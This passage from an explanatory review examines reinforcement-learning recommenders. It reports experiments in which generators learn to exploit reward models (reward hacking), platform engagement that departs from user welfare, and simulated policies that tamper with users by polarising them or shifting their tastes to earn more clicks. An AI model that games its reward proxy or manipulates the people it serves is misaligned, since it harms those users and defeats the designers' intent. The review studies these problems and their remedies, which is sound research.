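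Platforms need a reward model because their logs record responses only to items that users saw. They usually use their existing ranking model, which was trained on the same logs. Those logs contain little or no data that could correct the model's mistakes about new, obscure or rarely shown items. This matters less in ordinary use, because the model mostly scores items like those in its training data. But a generator under training can suggest anything, and it is rewarded for suggestions that the ranking model overrates. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates values for the same reason.

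Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, measured how much a ranker helps at JD.com, a Chinese online shop. In lists of 50 products suggested by a generator, the product the customer chose was on average in position 15.8 in the generator's own ordering and 15.3 in the ranker's. With lists of 128, which contain more unusual products, the ranker placed it slightly further down the list than the generator did. Averaged over all customers, the ranker therefore added almost nothing to the generator's own ordering.

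### Reward up, recommendations worse

Several experiments have caught reward hacking in the act, nearly all of them with shopping data. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, introduce a training method called ReRe and compare four rewards on Amazon reviews of industrial and scientific products. The generator had to predict the next product that each customer reviewed. The hit rate is the share of cases in which that product was among its ten suggestions:

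| Reward for a suggestion | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 1 if it is exactly the right product, otherwise 0 | 17.05% |
| The same, with a penalty for wrong products the generator thought likely | 17.07% |
| "Semantic": how closely its text resembles that of the right product | 5.87% |
| "Collaborative": its score from a conventional recommender | 8.89% |

During training, the semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising while the recommendations became less accurate. The collaborative scores came from SASRec, a conventional recommender whose own recommendations had a hit rate of 10.88%. The generator had therefore learned to get high scores from SASRec while recommending worse products than SASRec would have chosen.

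Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, split each such score into the product's average across all customers and the difference between this customer's score and that average. They found that the generator exploits the average. Suppose shampoo A scores 5.0 on average and 5.2 for one customer, while shampoo B scores 3.0 on average and 4.5 for the same customer. The raw score favours A, but subtracting the averages leaves 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B, so B suits this customer unusually well. A generator trained on raw scores can do well by recommending products like A to everybody.

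To test this, they trained generators on each part separately, using Amazon data on beauty and sports products. They also counted how many different products the generator ranked first for at least one customer:

| Training reward | Beauty: hit rate | Beauty: products ranked first | Sports: hit rate | Sports: products ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 8.51% | 1,317 | 4.73% | 840 |
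| Raw collaborative score | 8.43% | 837 | 4.18% | 169 |
| Product's average only | 3.18% | 32 | 3.06% | 15 |
| Score minus average | 8.13% | 1,830 | 4.33% | 699 |
| Score minus average, divided by its usual spread | 8.18% | 1,915 | 4.64% | 1,652 |
| Right or wrong product, with ranking penalty | 8.76% | 1,659 | 4.95% | 788 |

When the product's average was the only reward, 15,750 beauty customers received just 32 different first recommendations. Random rewards barely changed the variety, so reinforcement learning itself was not the cause. SASRec was also able to make personal recommendations, since it ranked 3,407 different beauty products first when used directly.

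In the beauty data, the raw score barely changed the hit rate, but more than a third of the products that had ranked first for at least one customer no longer ranked first for anyone. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this. The losses fell on less popular products. Among customers whose next product was moderately popular, the raw score lowered the hit rate by 9% to 56%, depending on the dataset and how the researchers coded the products. On a social platform, the equivalent would be a feed that gives a growing share of exposure to creators who already have broad appeal.

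### How well the remedies work

Li and colleagues' corrections take little computation, because each product's average and spread are calculated only once, before training. The corrections gave more variety than the raw score in every setting tested and with four scoring models, though not always as much as imitation alone. Making the generator stay closer to its starting point, a standard precaution against reward hacking, hardly helped. With the product codes used in the table, neither correction brought the hit rate back to its level before reinforcement learning. Some products have a high average because most people like them, and subtracting the average discards that information too. With another way of coding products, the corrected rewards raised accuracy slightly above the starting point.

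Rule-based rewards do not use the scoring model. The right-or-wrong reward, with its ranking penalty, gave the best hit rates in the table, and Tan and colleagues found much the same. This is partly because the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing, agreement with the log. The rule gives no reward for a product that the customer would have preferred but never came across, so it does not remove the bias towards what people have already seen. It also gives little information about most suggestions, since nearly all of them are wrong and score zero.

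JD.com's *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such a reward more informative by giving partial credit for each correct piece of a product's three-part code. Most of the credit is for the first piece, which fixes the broad category. If each piece counted half as much as the one before, a suggestion with only the last piece wrong would still score 0.86 out of 1. The generator also receives an instruction to aim for a click, an addition to the basket or an order, so engineers need not balance these goals inside one reward. A second copy of the model, which is given the customer's next actions, guides the training. The company reports 1.6 to 4.4% more purchases per visitor than with its previous system, but it changed so much at once that the new reward's share of the gain is unknown.

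Xu and colleagues kept the ranker as a reward model. They always trained the generator to imitate the log, but added the ranker's reward only when two conditions held. The generator had to have placed the right product outside the top third of its list, and the ranker had to place that product in its own top third and rank products suggested for other customers near the bottom. In lists of 50, only 11.6% of cases met both conditions.

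In those cases the ranker moved the right product up by 23 places on average. This overstates the ranker's advantage, because the conditions select cases in which it did better than the generator. When Xu and colleagues applied only the first condition, the ranker put the right product in position 18.7 on average, compared with 30.1 for the generator. A random order would have put it at about 25 on average, so the ranker's order is informative in difficult cases, though less than the 11-place gap suggests.

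After training, the methods compared as follows. An invalid code is one that matches no real product:

| Training | Hit rate | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Ranker's reward only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Imitation and ranker's reward in every case | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| Imitation, with the ranker's reward used selectively | 11.63% | 0.27% |

Training on the ranker's reward alone raised the ranker's scores but lowered accuracy, as in the Amazon experiments. The advantage of using the reward selectively is less certain than the table suggests. The table gives a gain of 0.57 percentage points over using the reward in every case, but when Xu and colleagues split the same test into five equal groups by difficulty, the gains averaged about 0.05 points, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

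In A/B tests, selective use raised the click rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, while using the reward in every case changed neither significantly. The two tests ran in different weeks against different versions of the shop, so their results are not directly comparable. Selective use has not eliminated the problem, and the team trained on only a week of data, partly because larger training sets had led to severe reward hacking under the standard method.

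Another possibility is to replace the ranker with a simulated user. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on the histories of people on a short-video platform, each 150 videos long. Given a history and a new video, the model predicts whether the person will like, share, save or dislike the video and what comment they might write. A smaller recommender then suggests several items for the same history, and the simulated user's reactions are the reward. No real person has to see the bad suggestions, and each suggestion can be tested on the same simulated user in the same situation, which is impossible in a live system.

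The researchers report that the small recommender matched or beat much larger language models at picking a user's preferred item from a list of candidates. The test used Amazon and Google reviews and no live users, and the only reward was the simulated user's predicted star rating. The simulator may generalise better than a ranker because it starts from a language model that already contains general knowledge about the world. But it is still a reward model trained on responses to what a platform chose to show, and a recommender trained against it for long enough could learn the simulator's mistakes too.

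## Does more engagement mean that users are better off?

The reward models described above failed because they mispredicted what people would choose. Even if a platform removed every such error and rewarded its policy for people's actual use, it would still be assuming that using the platform more makes people better off.

There are good reasons to assume that more engagement means users are better off. A platform has engagement data on every user within seconds of each decision, while surveys get far fewer responses, and only from people willing to answer. Behaviour is also harder to misreport than opinion, since people can say they prefer documentaries without watching any, but their viewing history records what they watched. People also tend to return to what they value. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. If that inference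 is correct, a policy that raises use also raises welfare, and the platform doesn't need to survey its users.

### When people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a formal model in which more engagement doesn't imply that users are better off, even if the platform cares only about its users. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away.

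The user in this model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgement counts as the user's welfare. Each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Its appetite is limited: after each item, it wants another with probability q. While the appetite lasts, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. If the user opens the app at all, then on average

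session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the term with q covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the term with p covers the overrun, which is the items the user watched after wanting to stop. The overrun makes the session longer and the user worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

Take a user for whom q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1:

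| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Overrun | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

If a platform made its feed steadily more moreish, sessions would grow by half and then stop altogether. A visit at p = 0.9 would leave the user worse off by 4, so the user's reflective self would not open the app. This resembles a heavy user suddenly deleting their account.

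Better content can also produce sessions of 14 items. If p is 0 and the user's appetite is 14 items, welfare is 7, but the platform observes the same session length as when welfare is 1.

Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose v is 1.5 at p = 0 and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where a session lasts 11 items and welfare is 6. A platform that maximises session length raises p to 0.90, where sessions last almost 19 items and welfare is zero.

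Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have served them better. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

A platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether longer sessions leave users better off. It could ask people after a visit whether the time was well spent, and check whether the answers get worse as visits get longer. It could compare the time people say they want to spend with the time they do spend. It could also put a suggested break into the feed. If many users left at that point, that would indicate they had already wanted to stop. Longer sessions are also a warning sign if fewer people are opening the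 app.

This is a theoretical model, so it proves that the gap is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is. It also defines users' welfare as what they prefer on reflection, but a person who looks back sternly on an evening of silly videos may be undervaluing it.

### What it costs to teach the system

Users who notice the problem can try to correct it by skipping what they do not want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when doing so is worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The person's reflective self decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive self determines for how long. The service maximises listening time and uses each response to infer what kind of listener the person is.

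If enough other listeners want the singer, the service plays the singer by default. Our listener can change that only by refusing the singer's songs, and so giving up some enjoyment until the service adapts. This pays only for someone who looks ahead by more than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

interactions, where r is what each kind of music is worth to the listener. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the figure is 10. Teaching the system is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, though the listener then also loses less each time by giving in. People who do not look that far ahead accept the singer every time, and the service has no reason to change.

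A button for showing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm music, and the nuisance of pressing the button counts as 1, the button lowers the required horizon from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can press it and still play the singer some of the time. Shirali assumes that listeners know what each option is worth to them and that the service knows how each type of listener behaves, so real users would probably find the task harder.

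The analysis also weakens the argument that engagement data show what users like. Someone who skips a favourite song to influence later recommendations leaves a misleading record of their tastes.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' own ratings

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what a live ranking system selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 people. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological timeline reflects users'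 choices of whom to follow, without the ranking.

Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, roughly twenty each, in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it attacked the other political side, and said how it made them feel about both sides. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

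The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological timeline vary:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | | +0.24 |
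| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the engagement timeline to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tests how its rankings affect whether users come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, by 0.12, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results were similar when a language model, GPT-4, judged the tweets in place of the readers, so they are less likely to come from readers' own biases.

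The last row of the table bears most directly on welfare. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed does. But overall, people only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets, in an exploratory analysis they had not planned in advance. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This stated-preference timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and readers felt happier.

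Ranking tweets by what readers say they want reduced partisanship mostly by showing fewer tweets from their political opponents. It reduced hostility mostly by showing fewer attacks on the readers' own side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Ranking this way could therefore reinforce what people already believe. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. People may endorse a preference for their own political side on reflection, in which case asking them what they want will not remove it.

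When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility to political opponents instead of choosing at random. This small change sharply reduced hostility without increasing the number of tweets from the reader's own side. Each person's pool had only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so it may also have held few civil tweets from opponents that the person would have welcomed.

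The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they considered every tweet, although they would normally have scrolled past some. The audit measured feelings right after reading, so it cannot show whether they last. It tested Twitter's ranking system at the time, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, and did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It is relevant to reinforcement learning because a reward built from the same signals would push a policy towards the same tweets.

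### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A platform can also reward some kinds of engagement more than others. Facebook did this in January 2018 and said its aim was to improve users' welfare. Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that it would become "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. By the end of the month, Fortune (2018) reported that the changes had reduced time spent by roughly 5%.

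*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described what followed, using internal documents reviewed by the Wall Street Journal. Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to these documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the platform.

The company measured success in points. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted for how closely the people were connected. A comment earned the same points whether it was comforting or insulting. Before multipliers, a holiday photograph with 200 likes and 2 significant comments would earn 260 points, and a quarrel with 20 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 620.

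In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse, and company researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

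Publishers and political parties had adapted to the new weights. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that divisive posts spread while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Both had reasons to complain; BuzzFeed's traffic, for instance, had fallen by 13%. But Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

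Facebook's data scientists proposed that its ranking system stop boosting posts predicted to gain comments and shares through long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, to represent users' welfare, but a drop in this measure could now be a reason to reject a change meant to protect them.

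The company answered that any algorithm risks promoting some harmful content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook had a team to limit this. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and cited research finding that some of these divisions had been growing for decades. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

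The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what its managers decided, but weaker evidence of how much anger the new weights caused. For example, Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts before the change, after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and that conflict could explain much of the rise.

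### Would a longer horizon solve the problem?

Defenders of engagement can reply that people who regret the evenings they spend on a platform will eventually stop coming. If so, a platform that rewards its algorithm for return visits over months, and not only for immediate clicks, should eventually serve them well.

The reply is partly right. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model a platform whose content has separate effects on revenue and on the user's experience. Good and bad experiences add up to a level of satisfaction, which determines the chance that the user stays. Users who leave may return, but with a lower probability, and the platform cannot influence them while they are away. The platform maximises its discounted revenue.

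In a simplified version, users who leave never come back. One kind of content earns 3 per visit and keeps half the users for another visit, while a second, more satisfying kind earns 2 and keeps 90%. With a discount factor of 0.9, always showing the first kind brings in 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 5.5 per user, and always showing the second brings in 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 10.5. With a discount factor of 0.3, the first kind brings in more, 3.5 against 2.7. So the content with the highest immediate reward may not keep users coming back, and a platform that gives more weight to future rewards may treat its users better.

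But it does so only as far as satisfaction affects revenue. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of coming back whatever the platform shows. The lucrative content then brings in 15.8 from that user, while the satisfying content still brings in only 10.5, so the platform has no reason to offer more satisfying content to the people least likely to leave.

Calvano and colleagues find a related effect of "friction", the difficulty of getting people back once they have left. More friction usually lowers revenue, but it can increase use, because a platform that cannot easily win people back has more reason to keep them satisfied. They suggest that push notifications reduce friction, so notifications could weaken this incentive.

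In the potato-chip model, the user stays away only when a visit would do more harm than good, so the threat of losing that user protects them only from a net loss. In the table above, the longest sessions give the user no net benefit. Real users with better alternatives leave earlier than others, so falling user numbers would give a platform some warning. But even this depends on people correctly judging what a visit will be worth to them.

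### Coming back out of habit

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reviews a field experiment that the same researchers ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers count all six as social media, although browsers have many other uses.

They define addiction by two components, and the experiment tested for each separately. Habit formation means that using something now increases later use. Self-control problems mean that people end up using something more than they had intended.

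To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Without habit formation, use should have returned to its old level once the payments ended.

To test for self-control problems, they gave another random group an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. 89% of the group used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they didn't fully trust their future choices.

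Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

Social media may still make people better off overall. The researchers put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates they cite of the value users get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The payments improved an index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect on the index.

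The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so simply offering the tool would probably have achieved less. The experiment took place during the pandemic, before short videos became so common, and included nobody under 18.

A reward for retention doesn't distinguish between users who return because they value the app and users who return out of habit. One person may open an app each morning because they enjoy a friend's posts, and another because they opened it the previous few days. If both return after ten hours, a reward based on return times, like Kuaishou's, treats them the same. Optimizing over a longer horizon could make this worse, because the policy would also be rewarded for later use that comes from habits formed now. The experiment tested only reductions in use, but if habit works equally in the other direction, an extra hour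 a day for three weeks would still be adding about 13 minutes a day six weeks later.

The platform also can't rely on dissatisfied users to leave. The user in the potato-chip model correctly predicts how much they will use the platform and stays away in time, but participants consistently underestimated their future use of the apps. People may also return because other people are there. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) in which users valued a platform when they considered it in isolation, but the overall effect on welfare was negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off it. People who would prefer that the platform did not exist still have a reason to use it, because they would miss out if they left on their own.

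Habit is not necessarily harmful either, since it can reflect learning, as when someone gets more from a forum after coming to know its members. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what people would choose in advance. When people decide how much to use a feature next week, they will want to allow themselves more of it if it is merely engaging and restrict it if it is addictive. A platform could learn something about this by offering time limits to a random sample of users and seeing whether the people who return most often also set them.

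## Can a policy learn to change its users?

Because use is habit-forming, a platform can raise tomorrow's use by raising today's. It may be able to change users' tastes and opinions in a similar way, since what people watch affects what they will want to watch later. Return includes the reward from those later responses, so a policy that maximises return may do better by making users easier to engage, if it can, than by serving the tastes they already have.

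Suppose a feed shows one video a day for two days to a user who likes gardening. On the first day, the user has a 0.6 chance of watching a gardening video and a 0.4 chance of watching a political quarrel. Showing a quarrel that day changes the user's taste, so that on the second day the chances are 0.5 for gardening and 0.9 for another quarrel. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, showing gardening on both days has a return of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, and showing quarrels on both days has a return of 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.21. A policy that considers only the current day shows gardening twice. A far-sighted policy shows quarrels twice, giving up 0.2 on the first day to gain 0.3 on the second, which gives a higher return whenever γ is above two thirds.

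A policy can learn to change its users without being programmed to do so. In the log, people who saw a quarrel yesterday respond well to one today, and the Bellman equation credits the first quarrel with that later reward. A notification policy learns not to irritate people through the same calculation. Researchers call it user tampering when a system increases its future reward by changing what users want or how they behave, and would get less reward by serving their existing wants.

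### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a causal influence diagram to work out when tampering is possible. This is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A dashed arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it makes that decision.

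The simplest diagram of a recommender contains only recommendations, recorded behaviour and rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it leaves something out. Two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the user's interests, which the system cannot observe. Adding it reveals two routes to reward:

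recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use the first route, but a click earns the same reward by either.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system can influence users' interests and some such influence would raise its expected reward. A policy may still fail to learn it. A policy "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests. This definition only compares two policies, so it doesn't depend on what a system intends. However, it also covers harmless influence, such as spacing out someone's favourite topic so that they don't tire of it.

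### A policy that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns the system a reward of 1. The five users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The most left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one.

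The researchers gave the system one way to change users. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking posts from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average. This chance is capped at 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on work by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

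A policy trained by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 learned to exploit this effect. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarised in this simulation, and the policy showed posts that matched that user's existing tastes. The policy used the same three phases on partisan users who were not included in its training.

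A rough calculation explains the order. Showing the most left-wing user a right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks. If the factor averages 1.1, the post raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44, so eight of those posts make up the loss. The right-wing post is therefore worth showing early in a session of 30 posts, but not near the end.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends the first ten posts at random and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. It did about as well as the learned policy, which they take as evidence that a system may tamper with users even when a safer policy would do nearly as well. The comparison is imperfect because the simple rule also accidentally polarises partisan users, whose ten random posts include about three from the opposing side.

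### Why existing remedies do not fit

Researchers had already proposed remedies for a related problem, in which a system alters its own reward function so that easy outcomes score highly. A recommender that tampers with users instead changes how people respond to recommendations. Its reward function stays the same, so a click is still worth 1.

Kasirzadeh and Evans show that this difference makes most of the remedies fail, because those remedies work only if the hidden quantity that the system might tamper with doesn't affect what the system observes next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, and the system observes clicks, which depend on those interests. Removing clicks from the observations would break the connection, but the system could then no longer learn what people like.

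One remedy that could carry over in principle is to build a separate model of a user's preferences and reward the policy for the engagement that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. Changing the user would then not increase the policy's reward. But people also change on their own. Someone who develops an interest in politics would keep getting a feed based on their old tastes unless engineers updated the model. To update it safely, they would need to know which changes the policy had caused.

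### Whose preferences should count?

Telling a system to respect the user's preferences doesn't settle the matter. The listener in Shirali's model had conflicting wants, but they stayed the same throughout a session. When preferences change, the system also needs to know which version to respect. The gardening example gives a different answer for each:

| Taste used to judge both days | Gardening on both days | Quarrels on both days |
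|---|---|---|
| The user's taste on each day | 1.14 | **1.21** |
| The user's original taste | **1.14** | 0.76 |
| The taste that quarrels produce | 0.95 | **1.71** |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that reinforcement learning recommenders in effect maximise the first row, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. They illustrate the danger with Bob, who currently does not want to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. He scores the first one he is shown at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100, so the total becomes positive with the third.

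Judging everything by original preferences would protect Bob only if he started using the system before he became a believer. If he started afterwards, the system would keep him a believer and try to restore his belief if he changed his mind. Respecting original preferences can also change a person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is.

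Judging by the user's final tastes gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, since any change counts as a success if the person ends up approving of it. Another option is to judge by reflective preferences, meaning what people would want after careful thought. The gardener might, on reflection, welcome an interest in politics but not in quarrels. Reflective preferences cannot be read from clicks, so somebody has to decide what they would be. Even if that decision is right, the system may still change the person, as it changes the poet.

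We cannot tell from the numbers alone which change is good. If we replace quarrels with opera, the same table describes someone who finds opera dull at first and comes to love it, and most people would think the system had helped that user. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in Bob's example seem desirable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. One uses the tastes people would have developed without the system, which allows for natural change but does not reward the system for helping someone develop better tastes than those. The most cautious permits a policy only if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing meets this condition. They conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful.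 This problem matters most for services such as teaching and therapy, whose purpose is to change people.

### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest predicting how a new policy would change users before anybody deploys it, as a practical compromise. They train a model on logs of what people saw and chose. The model infers each user's current tastes and predicts the next choice. Repeating this step can simulate how tastes would develop under a policy that no real user has encountered.

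Carroll and colleagues compare the predictions with two reference points: the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They do not claim that either is ideal. The penalised policy's reward gives equal weight to how well its choices score by the user's current tastes and by each of the two reference points.

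They tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever the feed made rewarding. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which gave a policy a reason to push people towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of what users chose:

| Value judged by | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic, penalised | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
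| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted policy got the most engagement by making choices that users would originally have considered worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which few platforms would accept without outside pressure.

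The researchers trained these policies directly on the simulated users. When they used the learned model instead, as a platform would have to, the penalty still worked and the loss of engagement was about 14%. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised policy's combined score on the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It ranked the policies correctly, so its estimates could serve as a warning but not as exact measurements. The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and nobody can observe a real user's tastes to check it.

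### Does a short horizon prevent tampering?

The simplest precaution would be to stop the policy from looking ahead. In the gardening example, any discount factor below two thirds is enough. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon rules out some kinds of influence and removes the incentive for others. But they also prove that, in a simple class of cases where a user can change once and never change back, a policy with a long enough horizon will cause the change if it allows any increase in average reward.

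Suppose changing a user's taste lowers the reward by 0.2 once and then raises it by 0.01 at every later visit. The change increases the total discounted reward only if γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 20, which means a discount factor γ above about 0.952. Some live systems discount later rewards much more heavily. Douyin's policy for paying people to watch advertisements halves the weight of a reward with every 15 minutes of delay. Kuaishou's retention system uses a factor of 0.95 between visits, just below the threshold in this example. At that factor, an extra 0.02 per visit would make the change worthwhile.

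A short horizon can also make things worse, because a policy that optimizes for immediate engagement will use clickbait even though it erodes trust later. A policy with a longer horizon may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

It is also hard to make sure that a system really is myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive to do this is "hidden" if the learning method does not respond to it, and changing the method can reveal it.

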